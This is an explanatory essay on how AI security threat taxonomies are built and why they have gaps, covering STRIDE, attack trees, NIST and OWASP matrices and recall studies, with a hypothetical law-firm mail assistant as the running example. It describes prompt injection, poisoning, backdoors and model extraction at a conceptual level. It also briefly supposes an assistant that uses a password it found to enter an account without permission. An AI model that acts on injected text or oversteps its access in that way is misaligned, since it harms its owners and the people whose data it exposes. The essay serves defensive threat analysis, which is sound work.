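# Listing every AI security threat: how threat taxonomies are built and how their gaps are found

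## What is a threat taxonomy, and what could "complete" mean?

A threat taxonomy is a list of the ways someone or something could damage a system's security, sorted into defined categories. Computer security specialists have compiled such lists since the 1970s, first for operating systems, later for networks and business software, and now for AI. Designers use them to check what a new product must withstand, incident responders to sort reports, and managers to decide where to spend money. They all have reason to want a list with nothing missing, and compilers often call their lists comprehensive or exhaustive. Those words can refer to several different claims, including one that is trivially true and one that nobody can check.

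Several organizations publish lists that cover AI threats or risks. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a ranked list of ten leading risks for applications that use large language models. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, keeps public catalogues of attack techniques, including one for AI systems. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and general guidance on assessing risk. The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database of risks that researchers collected from many earlier classifications.

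### Threats, vulnerabilities, risks

An email program might include an assistant built on a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to produce more of it. The assistant reads incoming messages, summarizes them, drafts replies and, if its owner allows it, sends them. It counts as an agent because it takes actions through tools.

A threat to this product is a way its security could be harmed. For example, a stranger could send a message whose wording steers the assistant into forwarding private mail. The vulnerability is the weakness that makes this possible: the model takes in the stranger's text together with the owner's instructions and can't reliably tell them apart. Risk also takes into account how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The same vulnerability poses a much larger risk to a law firm that lets the assistant send mail unattended than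 to someone whose assistant only summarizes newsletters. An attack technique is the method an attacker uses, such as placing the text where a human reader would overlook it.

The word "something" in the definition of a threat is deliberately broad enough to include causes other than attackers. *Evaluation of Comprehensive Taxonomies for Information Technology Threats* (Launius, 2020) follows NIST's guide to risk assessment, which separates the source of a threat from the event it causes and counts human error, equipment failure and natural disaster among the sources. On that view, a flood in the data centre that stores the mail belongs on the list. Anyone who counts only attackers as sources has already narrowed the list's scope, meaning the systems, attackers and harms it is meant to cover.

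Enumeration is the attempt to list every threat within a stated scope. A taxonomy sorts those threats into categories, and a ranking orders them by priority. One document can do all three, as in the Open Threat Taxonomy that James and Kelli Tarala released in 2015. Launius notes that it is unusual in giving each threat action a priority score from one to five, based on its contributors' consensus. It matters which task a compiler has taken on, because a threat missing from a top ten may simply have ranked lower, whereas any threat within scope that is missing from an enumeration is a gap.

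Seven attacks on AI systems come up again and again in these lists:

- Prompt injection: an attacker writes text that the model will read, with wording meant to change what the model does.
- Data poisoning: an attacker slips false or manipulated examples into the training data so that the finished model misbehaves.
- Backdoor: an attacker plants a hidden behaviour in a model, which stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears in the input.
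- Evasion: an attacker alters an input, often slightly, so that the model misjudges it, as when a spam filter passes a doctored message.
- Model extraction: an attacker puts many queries to a model and uses the answers to build a copy of it.
- Membership inference: an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data.
- Theft of model weights: an attacker copies the file of learned numbers that makes up the model.

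### Three scopes under one name

All seven are attacks on AI systems. People also use "AI security" to refer to attacks carried out with AI. A fraudster might use the same language model to write persuasive letters to strangers. Nothing is wrong with the model's own security then, and the victims may not use AI at all. An AI system can also cause an intrusion with no attacker involved, by acting without authorization. For example, if the owner asks the assistant to clear a backlog, it might find a password in an old message and use it to open an account it has no permission to enter.

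These scopes overlap in some cases. A successful prompt injection also ends with the assistant doing something its owner never authorized, so whoever compiles a taxonomy needs a rule for such cases. One workable rule would be to ask whether an attacker initiated the events.

Researchers disagree over scope. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, describe security as protecting a system from malicious outsiders and safety as preventing the system from harming the world. Under that division, attacks on AI systems fall under security and uncontrolled AI falls under safety. Qi and colleagues report that some other writers treat many security problems as part of safety, while some treat security as the larger field. Research funders have also separated the two. The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning-enabled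 systems excluded work on securing such systems against adversaries, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a separate programme on that work.

Whether a list of threats is complete depends on its scope, as a dispute over jailbreaks shows. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to produce answers its developer trained it to refuse. Critics of jailbreak research object that the bomb-making advice a jailbroken model gives is naive and impractical, so little follows from it. Qi and colleagues answer that the refusal is a property of the system, and that breaking it is a security failure regardless of how useful the advice is. Both positions can be right about the same model. A list of practical harms could omit the jailbreak and still be complete, while a list of broken protections would have to include it. We therefore can't judge a complaint that a list is incomplete without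 knowing which scope the critic has in mind.

### The classic tests

Security researchers developed standards for such lists well before the current interest in AI. *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (Howard and Longstaff, 1998) gives six, citing a 1994 book by Edward Amoroso. The last column of the table below applies them to the mail assistant.

| Test | What it requires | A way to fail it |
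|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | An attack that fits one category fits no other | "Hostile email" and "data theft" both take in the forwarded private mail |
| Exhaustive | The categories together include all possibilities | No category fits an outsider who merely uses the assistant's computing time for free |
| Unambiguous | The categories are precise, whoever does the classifying | "Extraction" may mean copying the model or recovering its training data |
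| Repeatable | Classifying the same thing again gives the same result | Two analysts file one incident in different places |
| Accepted | The categories are logical and intuitive enough to win general approval | Every vendor keeps its own names |
| Useful | The categories give insight into the field | Everything lands under "misuse" |

The failure over "extraction" occurs in published work. Qi and colleagues use "extraction attacks" for recovering training data, whereas model extraction, as defined above, means copying the model. It is no easier to make categories mutually exclusive. A single attack can be both data poisoning, which describes how the attacker gets in, and a backdoor, which is what the attacker leaves behind.

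*How to systematically classify computer security intrusions* (Lindqvist and Jonsson, 1997) partly addresses this kind of overlap by classifying intrusions from a realistic experiment along two "dimensions", technique and result. The forwarded mail would then be classified as prompt injection under technique and as loss of confidentiality under result, with no need to choose between them. According to *OpenSCV* (Vidal, Ivaki and Laranjeiro, 2023), Lindqvist and Jonsson also asked that a taxonomy be unambiguous, useful, comprehensible to people who are not security experts, and faithful to existing terminology where possible. The last requirement matters because the same vulnerability can otherwise end up with several names. Vidal and colleagues found that one tool for finding flaws in smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) reported "balance equality" where another reported "incorrect-equality"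 for the same vulnerability.

Howard and Longstaff applied the six tests to earlier lists, and the plain lists of terms did poorly. One had 24 entries, including both viruses and logic bombs, even though a virus may contain a logic bomb. They argued that better terms would not solve the problem, because real attackers combine several methods, so one incident belongs in several categories. They thought more highly of categories that researchers had drawn from records of actual abuse. Amoroso had complained that one such scheme, with eight types of attack, was harder to remember than the usual three types of threat, but conceded that its basis in real events made it hard to dispute. The tests therefore conflict with one another, and Howard and Longstaff expected any satisfactory taxonomy to fall short on some of them.

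### One flaw, several places

Bishop and Bailey had made a more damaging criticism two years earlier, in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* (1996). They took biology as their model. Each species has one place in the hierarchy of kingdom, phylum, class and so on, and the names of its groups identify it. A vulnerability taxonomy that worked the same way would give every flaw a unique classification. People could then count the known flaws in each class and see where to concentrate their efforts.

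They examined three existing schemes. Two came from the operating-system security projects Protection Analysis and RISOS in the 1970s, and the third was a later one by Taimur Aslam. They then tried to classify two security flaws, and under every scheme the flaws could go in more than one place. The classification depended on the level of abstraction at which the analyst described the flaw, since a bug can look like one sort of mistake from inside the faulty program and another from the operating system underneath. A single counterexample is enough to disprove the claim that classification is unique, but a sample of two flaws cannot show how often the problem arises in daily use.

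The mail assistant has the same difficulty. An engineer would say that the model fails to separate instructions from data. The developer of the email program may say that the program sends messages without asking the owner to confirm. An administrator at the law firm would say that the assistant has more access than its job requires. All three correctly describe the same weakness. If a list has an entry for excessive access but none for prompt injection, the engineer would say it has a gap and the administrator would say it doesn't. They could then report different coverage (the share of a stated reference set that a list's entries account for) for the same list and the same incidents. Exclusivity matters because, without an agreed level of description, the number of gaps in a list isn't fixed.

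Agreeing on a viewpoint in advance helps. Lindqvist and Jonsson chose the system owner's viewpoint because they thought it would suit more people than that of developers and vendors. Other compilers let categories overlap. Trusted Introducer's *Incident Classification Taxonomy*, a working document for incident response teams, says that an incident may well involve several classes. It also advises teams against exchanging data by subcategory, because doing so would cause confusion. Allowing overlap is sensible for routing reports, but the totals per category will add up to more than the number of incidents, and anyone who uses them to measure coverage has to allow for that.

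### Three meanings of "complete"

Researchers who study taxonomies do not agree on what completeness is either. *A compendium and evaluation of taxonomy quality attributes* (Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen, 2023) reviewed 324 publications from software engineering and information systems. Of these, 54 yielded 43 supposed quality attributes, but the review found no definition in the original works for 17 of the attributes. Comprehensiveness had four distinct definitions and was also called completeness, exhaustiveness and inclusiveness, among other names.

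Similarly worded definitions of completeness can make very different claims. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Taxonomies* (2025) adopts Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen's definition, "the capacity to categorize all objects within the taxonomy's target domain". *Towards an Improved Taxonomy of Attacks related to Digital Identities* (2024) requires a complete taxonomy to contain all objects, and uses "comprehensiveness" to mean that experts can understand it. The first definition is much easier to meet, because even a very short taxonomy can have categories broad enough to cover every object without listing each one.

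Here is one for the mail assistant, with two categories:

1. Attacks that work through text the assistant reads.
2. All other threats.

This taxonomy is complete by logic. Every threat either works through text that the assistant reads or does not, so the two categories are mutually exclusive and cover everything, including attacks not yet invented. It took no research to write, and it gives a defender almost nothing to act on, because the second category puts theft of the weights, a poisoned training set and a flood together. Such a class, which holds whatever the named ones leave out, is called a residual category.

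The same holds for longer lists. Let *U* be all the threats within scope and *C*₁ to *C*ₖ the named categories. The residual category is then *R* = *U* − (*C*₁ ∪ … ∪ *C*ₖ), so the named categories and *R* together make up *U* whatever the names are. If a team sorts 200 recorded incidents with such a list, all 200 are guaranteed to fit. The number that fall in *R* shows how well the named categories describe the record. They describe it well if 4 incidents fall in *R* and hardly at all if 150 do, but the compiler could truthfully claim full coverage either way.

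Howard and Longstaff noted in their review that a well-known taxonomy of security flaws, by Carl Landwehr and colleagues, included several "other" categories. They took this as a sign that its list of flaws might not be exhaustive. In the logical sense, an "other" category makes a classification exhaustive, because it covers whatever the named categories leave out. Howard and Longstaff were using "exhaustive" in a different sense, to mean that the list names every kind of flaw, and an "other" category suggests that the compilers could not do that.

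A short list of categories is inadequate even without a residual category. A traditional scheme divides attacks by result into corruption of information, leakage of information and denial of service. Howard and Longstaff observed that many attacks fit one of these, but some do not, such as an intruder using a machine's resources without degrading anyone's service. They also observed that so few categories provide limited insight. For the mail assistant, leakage would include membership inference, weight theft and the forwarded mail, which need quite different defences.

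A list is complete relative to a set of sources when it has an entry for every threat named in them. Vidal and colleagues collected 357 vulnerability definitions from 49 research works on detecting flaws in smart contracts, compared them with existing classifications, and built their taxonomy from the bottom up. Another researcher could check its completeness by searching the same 49 works for a definition it doesn't cover.

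A list can be complete relative to its sources and still miss threats, because the sources may have gaps or go out of date. Vidal and colleagues describe a 2017 classification with 12 vulnerabilities, a 2020 one with 18 and a 2022 one with 54. Some of that growth may come from finer splitting rather than new discoveries, for the reasons that Bishop and Bailey gave. But by the time of the review, two popular schemes had not been updated since 2018, and detection tools were finding vulnerabilities that had no accurate description.

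Covering the literature on threats is also easily confused with covering the threats themselves. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) sorts the people who might misuse open-weight AI models, whose weights are published by their developers. One of its quality checks, from a widely used method by Nickerson and colleagues, is whether a taxonomy's developers have examined all the objects or a representative sample of them. Here the objects would be threat actors. The paper meets the check by pointing to a full review of the literature on cyber threats and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, though elsewhere it calls this review targeted. That may be the best evidence available before a model's release, but it supports completeness only relative to that literature, which would not include an actor no analyst has yet written about.

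Most readers probably take "complete" to mean complete relative to the world, with an entry for every real threat within the list's scope. Verifying this would require comparing the list with the full set of real threats, which nobody has. The size of that unknown set is also the denominator of recall, the share of real threats that an analysis finds. One new attack with no entry refutes a claim of completeness, but a year without one does little to confirm it, because perhaps nobody looked, or somebody looked and kept the result private.

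The number of threats also changes over time. Qi and colleagues describe security as a contest in which attackers adapt to each defence. A developer who connects the mail assistant to a calendar also creates new threats. Fred Cohen, whom Howard and Longstaff quote, thought that a complete list was impossible because there are "a potentially infinite number of different problems". His published lists had 39 terms in 1995 and 96 in 1997.

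A defender can sometimes prevent attacks without listing them all. Bishop (1999), in *Vulnerabilities Analysis*, proposed breaking vulnerabilities down into small "primitive conditions" that must hold for them to exist. He hypothesized that preventing those conditions would prevent the vulnerabilities, including unknown ones. If the mail assistant cannot send anything until its owner approves the message, an injected instruction cannot by itself make it email the firm's files to a stranger, however the attacker words it. The approval requirement protects against that whole family of attacks, but not against attacks that depend on other conditions. Someone still has to list those conditions.

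## How are threats derived from a description of the system?

A list compiled from past attacks or earlier lists contains only threats that somebody has already noticed. The designers of a new product want to know its threats before the first attack, so they often start from a description of the product. They draw its parts and ask the same questions about each one. Security specialists call this threat modelling. It lets a team show that it considered every part of the drawing, but researchers who measured the results found that analysts still miss many threats.

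### From a drawing to a set of questions

STRIDE is a popular technique that Microsoft developed and uses on its own products. *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) breaks it into four steps.

The analyst begins with a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element: external entities such as users, processes (running software), data stores, and the data flows that connect them. The analyst first draws the whole system as one box, then splits it into its main components. One round of splitting is often enough. The analyst also writes down assumptions, for example that an attacker can listen in on the network. Many analysts add trust boundaries, lines that mark where data passes between components controlled by different parties. Data that crosses such a line deserves more suspicion because the receiving party can't be sure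 where it came from.

In the second step the analyst matches each element to threat categories. STRIDE has six, and their initials make up the name:

- Spoofing: a person or program passes for a legitimate user or program.
- Tampering: an attacker changes data or software without permission.
- Repudiation: a user can deny having done something.
- Information disclosure: someone obtains information they should not see.
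- Denial of service: an attacker makes a resource unavailable to its users.
- Elevation of privilege: an attacker gains access to resources that the system normally protects.

A fixed rule determines which categories apply to which kind of element.

| Element | Categories that apply | Number |
|---|---|---|
| External entity | Spoofing, repudiation | 2 |
| Process | All six | 6 |
| Data store | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 3 |
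| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 3 |

The rule saves work and is mostly common sense. A data flow, for instance, has no privileges that an attacker could gain.

In the third step, the analyst goes through a checklist of concrete threats for each match. Microsoft's reference book contains 12 of these checklists, laid out as trees that sometimes refer to one another. The analyst discards any threat that the assumptions rule out. For example, if the network connections are unencrypted, weaknesses in an encryption protocol don't matter. The last step is to document the remaining threats, which Scandariato and colleagues had their participants do by writing short scenarios of each attack.

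### Twenty-nine cells for the mail assistant

Suppose the law firm's diagram of its mail assistant has eight elements. It shows one user, two processes (the model and an email tool), and one document store, which holds past mail and the firm's files. The other four elements are data flows: requests from the user to the model, answers from the model to the user, text from the document store to the model, and finished messages from the model to the email tool.

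The user gets 2 cells, the two processes get 6 each, the store gets 3 and the four flows get 3 each. That makes 2 + 12 + 3 + 12 = 29 cells. Here are eight of them, each with one threat filled in:

| Element | Category | A threat in that cell |
|---|---|---|
| User | Spoofing | A thief with the owner's password gives the assistant orders |
| User | Repudiation | The owner denies having asked for a message that went out |
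| Model | Tampering | Text in a stored message changes what the model does |
| Model | Information disclosure | The model quotes one client's file in a letter to another client |
| Model | Denial of service | Someone sends so much text that the assistant uses up its computing budget |
| Email tool | Elevation of privilege | A stranger gets the tool to send mail from the owner's account |
| Document store | Tampering | An intruder alters a contract before the model summarizes it |
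| Flow of text to the model | Information disclosure | An eavesdropper reads the firm's files in transit |

Prompt injection appears twice in this table. An analyst thinking about the model would file it under tampering, while one thinking about the email tool would file it under elevation of privilege. It could also go under spoofing, since the stranger's text passes for a request from the owner. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, allows for this overlap by labelling each risk with one or more of the six categories. The overlap may help analysts find threats, because one who overlooks prompt injection in one cell may still find it in another.

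None of the 29 cells is specific to training-data poisoning, because the diagram shows a running product and the model was complete before the firm installed it. To include training, the firm would have to draw a store of training data (3 cells), a training process (6), a flow from one to the other (3) and a flow that carries the finished weights to the model (3). The total would rise to 44, and poisoning would fall under "tampering with the store of training data". But a law firm that buys its model has little reason to draw any of this. An experienced analyst might still think of poisoning when considering "tampering with the model", but nothing in the diagram would prompt the thought.

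*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) describes a partial workaround. The study applied three threat-modelling techniques to a system that uses generative AI and compared the findings with OWASP's top ten for language models. Data poisoning had no explicit entry in the STRIDE analysis, so the researchers classified it as tampering. This worked because they defined poisoning as putting manipulated data into a workflow that uses a language model. The diagram has an arrow for data that arrives while the product is running, but not for examples that someone slipped into the training set a year earlier. The techniques best covered threats that involve inputs and interaction with the model, which are the ones a diagram of a running product would bring to mind.

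The diagram also omits the strangers who write to the firm. Adding them as a second external entity, with one flow for incoming mail and one for outgoing, adds 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 cells, for a total of 37 instead of the original 29. Both drawings are reasonable, and an analyst could fill in every cell of either. The second makes it much harder to forget that outsiders write some of the text the model reads.

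### Starting from what the attacker wants

An attack tree goes in the opposite direction. The analyst writes the attacker's goal at the top and asks how someone could reach it, then asks the same about each answer. Under an OR branch any one of the listed ways is enough. Under an AND branch the attacker needs all of them. A small tree for the goal "read the firm's private mail" might have these branches, joined by OR:

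- *A*: log in as the owner.
- *B*: copy the document store.
- *C*: make the assistant forward the mail. This is an AND branch with three conditions: the attacker gets text in front of the model (*C*₁), the model acts on it (*C*₂), and the email tool sends the message without the owner's approval (*C*₃).
- *R*: any other way.

In logical notation, the goal is *G* = *A* ∨ *B* ∨ (*C*₁ ∧ *C*₂ ∧ *C*₃) ∨ *R*. Suppose the firm prevents *A* and *B* and requires the owner's approval for every message, which makes *C*₃ false. The whole *C* branch is then false, because it requires all three conditions. *G* reduces to *R*, so the mail is safe only if there is no other way to reach it. Without *R*, the same reasoning would seem to prove that nobody could read the mail. The residual branch prevents that mistake but doesn't identify the other ways. Every OR branch further down the tree needs a residual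 branch too.

If the analyst forgets a condition under AND, the attack looks easier than it is, and the firm may spend too much on preventing it. Forgetting an alternative under OR is more dangerous because it makes the goal look harder to reach than it is, and people who review such trees are poor at noticing a missing branch.

Little direct evidence shows how many threats attack trees uncover. Scandariato and colleagues cite an experiment by Opdahl and Sindre in which 63 students used either attack trees or misuse cases, which describe ways to abuse each function of a system. Attack trees seemed to produce more threats, but the researchers did not assess whether the threats were correct. Both techniques rely on brainstorming, whereas STRIDE provides a checklist.

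*ThreatForest* (2026) presents a system in which several agents based on language models read a software repository and generate attack trees for it. To guard against invented threats, the developers tie the analysis to evidence from the repository, reject any output that refers to a component that doesn't exist, and ask a human expert to flag false positives. They did not measure how often the models invent threats. These precautions remove bad entries, but none is designed to add missing branches. A panel of language models scored the results, and the developers acknowledge that such a panel can share the generator's blind spots. A separate judge from a different model family came within one level of the panel's score on 97.6% of graded judgements. This suggests that the panel's scores weren't unusual, but both the panel and the judge could have overlooked the same problems.

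### Crossing the properties of attacks

A third approach is to choose several properties that every attack has, list the possible values of each, and consider the combinations. This requires neither a diagram of a particular product nor a particular goal. The best-known example for AI is NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, whose current edition is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). According to an OECD catalogue entry, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), the taxonomy covers the type of machine learning, the lifecycle stage at which the attack takes place, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

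A toy grid is enough to show how this works. Its values are simpler than those a standards body would use. Take two stages (training and use), three goals (disclose information, deceive the model, disrupt the service), three capabilities (alter the training data, alter an input, send queries) and two levels of knowledge (full knowledge of the model's inner workings, or none). There are 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 combinations. Some of the attacks defined earlier fit like this:

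| Attack | Stage | Goal | Capability | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training | Deceive | Alter the training data | None |
| Evasion | Use | Deceive | Alter an input | Full |
| Membership inference | Use | Disclose | Send queries | None |
| Model extraction | Use | Disclose | Send queries | None |

Poisoning now has an obvious place, which it lacked in the law firm's diagram, because training is one of the two stages. But membership inference and model extraction share a cell, so a compiler who moved on after finding one would miss the other. Theft of model weights has no cell, since none of the three capabilities is breaking into a server. Adding a fourth capability would fix that and raise the total to 48 cells, but the compiler could not have learned from the grid itself that the capability was missing.

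Many of the 36 cells make no sense or hold nothing of interest, so compilers of practical lists usually include only the combinations they could fill. Evasion belongs in two cells because it can succeed with or without full knowledge of the model.

The OWASP AI Exchange, an open online guide to AI security, publishes a matrix of this shortened kind in *AI Security Overview*. The matrix starts from the three attacker goals used above and six kinds of impact, such as loss of confidentiality for the training data or loss of integrity in the model's behaviour. Each row lists an affected asset, the impact on it, an attack surface, a lifecycle stage and the resulting threat. For example, data poisoning is in the row for attacks on the integrity of the model's behaviour through the engineering environment during development.

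The matrix has 18 threats, three of which apply to "any asset". Two of those three are catch-alls for threats outside the Exchange's scope: generic security threats to the running system, and generic threats to the development environment and supply chain. The Exchange covers threats to AI-specific assets, such as training data, and refers readers to other sources for the rest.

In December 2025 OWASP introduced the matrix as showing "all threats and risks". By August 2026 it had changed the wording to "the key threats and risks", which is easier to defend. Both versions had 18 entries, although some had been renamed by August. The August page also discusses systems that, like the mail assistant, fetch stored documents and add them to the model's input. It names manipulation of those documents as a threat, but the clickable version of the matrix has no row for it. The law firm's analyst does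 have a cell for tampering with the document store, although the firm's diagram lacked the poisoning that the matrix includes.

OWASP's shortened matrix doesn't record rejected combinations, so a reader can't tell whether the compilers considered a missing combination or overlooked it. For example, the only row for the availability of model behaviour covers attackers who exhaust the model's resources by using it. An attacker in the development environment could presumably also break the model. The compilers may have placed this threat under poisoning, or they may not have considered it.

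### What a completed set of cells guarantees

An analyst who fills in or explicitly rejects every cell can claim to have considered each combination of the listed elements and questions. This is another example of exhaustiveness by partition. It keeps a team from focusing on prompt injection and forgetting the email tool. It also lets someone else check the work, since a blank cell shows which combination was skipped.

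The claim doesn't extend to anything outside the drawing or the chosen properties, and it doesn't mean that the analyst thought of every threat within a cell. We can write recall as the product of two shares: *recall* = *d* × *f*, where *d* is the share of real threats that have a cell and *f* is the share of those that the analyst notices. If 80% of the real threats have a cell and the analyst notices half of those, recall is 40%, even though the analyst has ticked every cell. A better drawing raises *d*, and more skill or time may raise *f*.

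The matrix can also lead analysts to underestimate attacks with several steps. OWASP gives the example of an attacker who breaks into a development environment to steal a model, experiments on the copy to find inputs that fool it, and then uses those inputs against the deployed system. Each step has its own place in the matrix, so an analyst who considers one cell at a time may miss how the theft helps the attacker find the misleading inputs, and underestimate both.

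Agents make the diagram harder to draw. In ordinary software, the developers decide which component sends data to which. An agent that takes five steps and can choose any of ten tools at each step has 10⁵ = 100,000 possible sequences of calls. OWASP acknowledges that the paths an agent may take "cannot all be enumerated upfront" and recommends monitoring the agent and limiting its permissions while it runs. The analyst can still ask the 29 questions about the mail assistant's parts, but the arrows in the diagram show only what the designers expected to happen.

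A few extra questions can recover some of what a drawing leaves out. The December version of the Exchange had a decision tree with questions about who trains the model, who runs it, and whether the system adds untrusted text to the model's input. The law firm would answer that a supplier trains the model. That answer would lead it to the threat of a poisoned model from the supply chain, even though the firm had never drawn the training process.

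### How much do human analysts miss?

Scandariato and colleagues tested STRIDE on 57 final-year master's students in computer science. In the first two years of the study, 41 students in ten teams analysed a digital publishing system for newspapers. They had about 50 pages of documentation, 7.5 hours of lectures, Microsoft's catalogue of threat trees and about ten days to finish the work at home. Two security experts first decided which threats in the catalogue applied to the system, then independently checked the teams' findings.

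The average team reported 21.1 correct threats and 4.9 incorrect ones, and overlooked 38.7. On average, about four in five reported threats were correct (precision of 0.81), but teams missed nearly two thirds of the applicable threats (recall of 0.36). Teams identified 1.8 correct threats per hour, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up.

In the third year, 16 students in four teams analysed a version of the system to which they had added login and access controls. Their diagrams were more than three times as large. Precision was 0.76, recall 0.31 and productivity 0.5 threats per hour. Four teams are too few for firm conclusions, but these results give no reason to think that the earlier recall was due to chance.

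Recall varied widely between teams. In the first two years, one team found 53 of the 55 threats on its list (96%), and another found 8 of 60 (13%). Without the best team, average recall would have been about 29%. A thorough analysis is evidently possible with the technique, but most teams didn't produce one. It isn't clear that more time would have helped, since the researchers found no correlation between the time a team spent and the number of correct threats it reported.

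The teams overlooked more denial-of-service threats than any other kind, missing almost three times as many as they found. The researchers found no particular threat that every team missed. They had the impression that the teams were overwhelmed by the number of threats that applied. The denial-of-service checklist alone has up to 20 entries. Fully analyzing each element separately would have produced 214 threats on average, so the teams grouped similar elements, as Microsoft's documentation allows. The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty and did not seem to realize how much they had missed.

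The study measured recall against the applicable threats in Microsoft's catalogue, so a threat missing from the catalogue could never count as overlooked. A reported threat also had to match a catalogue entry to count as correct, so a team that reported a real threat outside the catalogue would have lost precision. Nobody knows what share of the real threats the catalogue contained, but if it was 80% and the teams found none of the others, average recall would have been about 0.29 (0.36 × 0.8) instead of 0.36.

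Students may also do worse than professionals, although these students had more training than the two hours or less that most practitioners at Microsoft reportedly received. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) notes that Scandariato and colleagues' values are similar to those from a controlled experiment, but warns that the conditions differed too much for a direct comparison. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared analysts in industry who assessed risk at the start with others who left it until the end. Those who began with risk found twice as many high-priority threats, while the others found more threats of medium and low priority and finished early. Two teams with equally long lists may therefore have missed quite different threats, which a single recall figure wouldn't show.

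### Do language models miss less?

Some studies of language models instead test how well they classify threats they are given. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), five models sorted threats to 5G mobile networks into the STRIDE categories, and the highest accuracy was 72%. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) uses six threats to examine whether further training on security and telecommunications text helps with the same task. Even perfect accuracy on this task would not show that a model can identify threats on its own.

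*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models that six tools had generated for two systems with biometric login against four baselines representing the work of human novices and experts. The generated threats bore some resemblance to the human ones, but the tools performed poorly, particularly at producing expert-level threats. The prompting method mattered about as much as the underlying model's ability to reason. Software matched the threats by comparing the meaning of sentences, which makes the test easy to repeat but might miss a match between two very different descriptions of the same threat.

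*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* used a larger reference set of 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. Three models, o1, o3 and Sonnet, applied STRIDE, either as one agent or as two working together. Their output lacked the depth and reliability of expert work, but it included plausible threats that were missing from the reference set. Strict scoring would count these as false positives, just as the STRIDE study penalized anything outside Microsoft's catalogue. Newer models now exist, so the results are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

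Experts' threat lists are an imperfect standard because experts may disagree with each other, describe threats at different levels of detail, or miss some. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the expert's list with a set of known flaws. The team chose two applications that had been deliberately built with vulnerabilities, 7 in one and 63 in the other, and gave two tools only the architecture, data flow diagrams and descriptions. The tools were Microsoft's threat-modelling tool, which is based on STRIDE, and the team's own ThreMoLIA, which uses GPT-5 with several threat frameworks, including ones for AI. An expert counted a vulnerability as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

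ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 vulnerabilities in its best configuration, and Microsoft's tool covered 39. The larger application, a fake bank, has an AI customer-support feature with 10 known vulnerabilities. The best ThreMoLIA configurations covered all 10, while Microsoft's tool missed them all. Adamov and colleagues changed the applications' names in case GPT-5's training data described them, though a model might still recognize their designs.

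The 93% coverage isn't directly comparable with the students' 36%, because the two figures measure different things. Adamov and colleagues did not count false positives, reasoning that a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching flaw. That is reasonable for threat modelling, but it lets a tool improve its score by listing more threats or by wording them broadly enough to cover several flaws. The researchers were also scoring their own product against a competitor on only two applications.

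Merging two sets of output gave the best result for the bank. With one added piece of project documentation, ThreMoLIA covered 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities, and with a second piece it covered 52. Together the two sets covered 58, including four vulnerabilities that the better set had missed.

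## How are lists compiled from papers, reports and interviews?

Compilers of published lists also merge findings, but from other people's papers and reports. They copy out every threat or risk that the sources name, remove duplicates and sort the rest into categories. If an entry doesn't fit any category, they change the categories. They stop at saturation, when new sources no longer change anything. The approach is inductive, meaning that the categories come from the material, whereas STRIDE's categories are set before the analyst looks at the product.

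Removing duplicates takes judgement because entries that share a name can describe different risks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "privacy", which can refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. Merging those two entries would lose a risk, but leaving one attack listed under two names makes the list longer without covering anything more.

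### A procedure with stopping conditions

Many researchers have built taxonomies without a stated procedure. *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) surveyed 73 papers that proposed new taxonomies in information systems, computer science and business. Thirty of the papers didn't identify their method. The survey classed 24 as intuitive, meaning the researchers chose whatever categories made sense to them.

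Nickerson and his co-authors wanted something more systematic. They define a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each with two or more characteristics, such that every object has exactly one characteristic in each dimension. Their procedure for building one has seven steps:

1. Choose a meta-characteristic, a general property from which all the characteristics must follow. The choice depends on who will use the taxonomy and what for.
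2. Decide when to stop.
3. Choose whether to work from examples or from concepts in this round.
4. Collect some objects, or propose some dimensions if working from concepts.
5. Identify what the objects have in common, or look for objects that have the proposed characteristics.
6. Create the taxonomy or revise it.
7. Check the stopping conditions, and go back to step 3 if the taxonomy fails any of them.

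Someone compiling a list should start from examples if they have plenty of data but little understanding of the field, and from concepts if they know the field well but have little data. They can switch to the other approach in a later round.

The compiler checks eight objective conditions before stopping. The compiler must have examined all the objects or a representative sample. The last round must have merged or split no objects, added no dimensions or characteristics, and merged or split no dimensions or characteristics. Every characteristic must have at least one object. The taxonomy must have no duplicate dimensions, no duplicate characteristics within a dimension, and no duplicate combinations of characteristics (cells). Five further conditions are subjective: the taxonomy should be concise, comprehensive, easy to extend, detailed enough to tell objects apart, and able to explain something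 about them.

Suppose the law firm uses this procedure on its mail assistant, with the attacker's way in as the meta-characteristic. It builds one dimension from four sources:

| Round | Threat in the new source | Change to the dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection; a stolen password | Create "text the model reads" and "user account" |
| 2 | Data poisoning | Add "training data" |
| 3 | Model extraction | Add "queries to the model" |
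| 4 | Membership inference | None |

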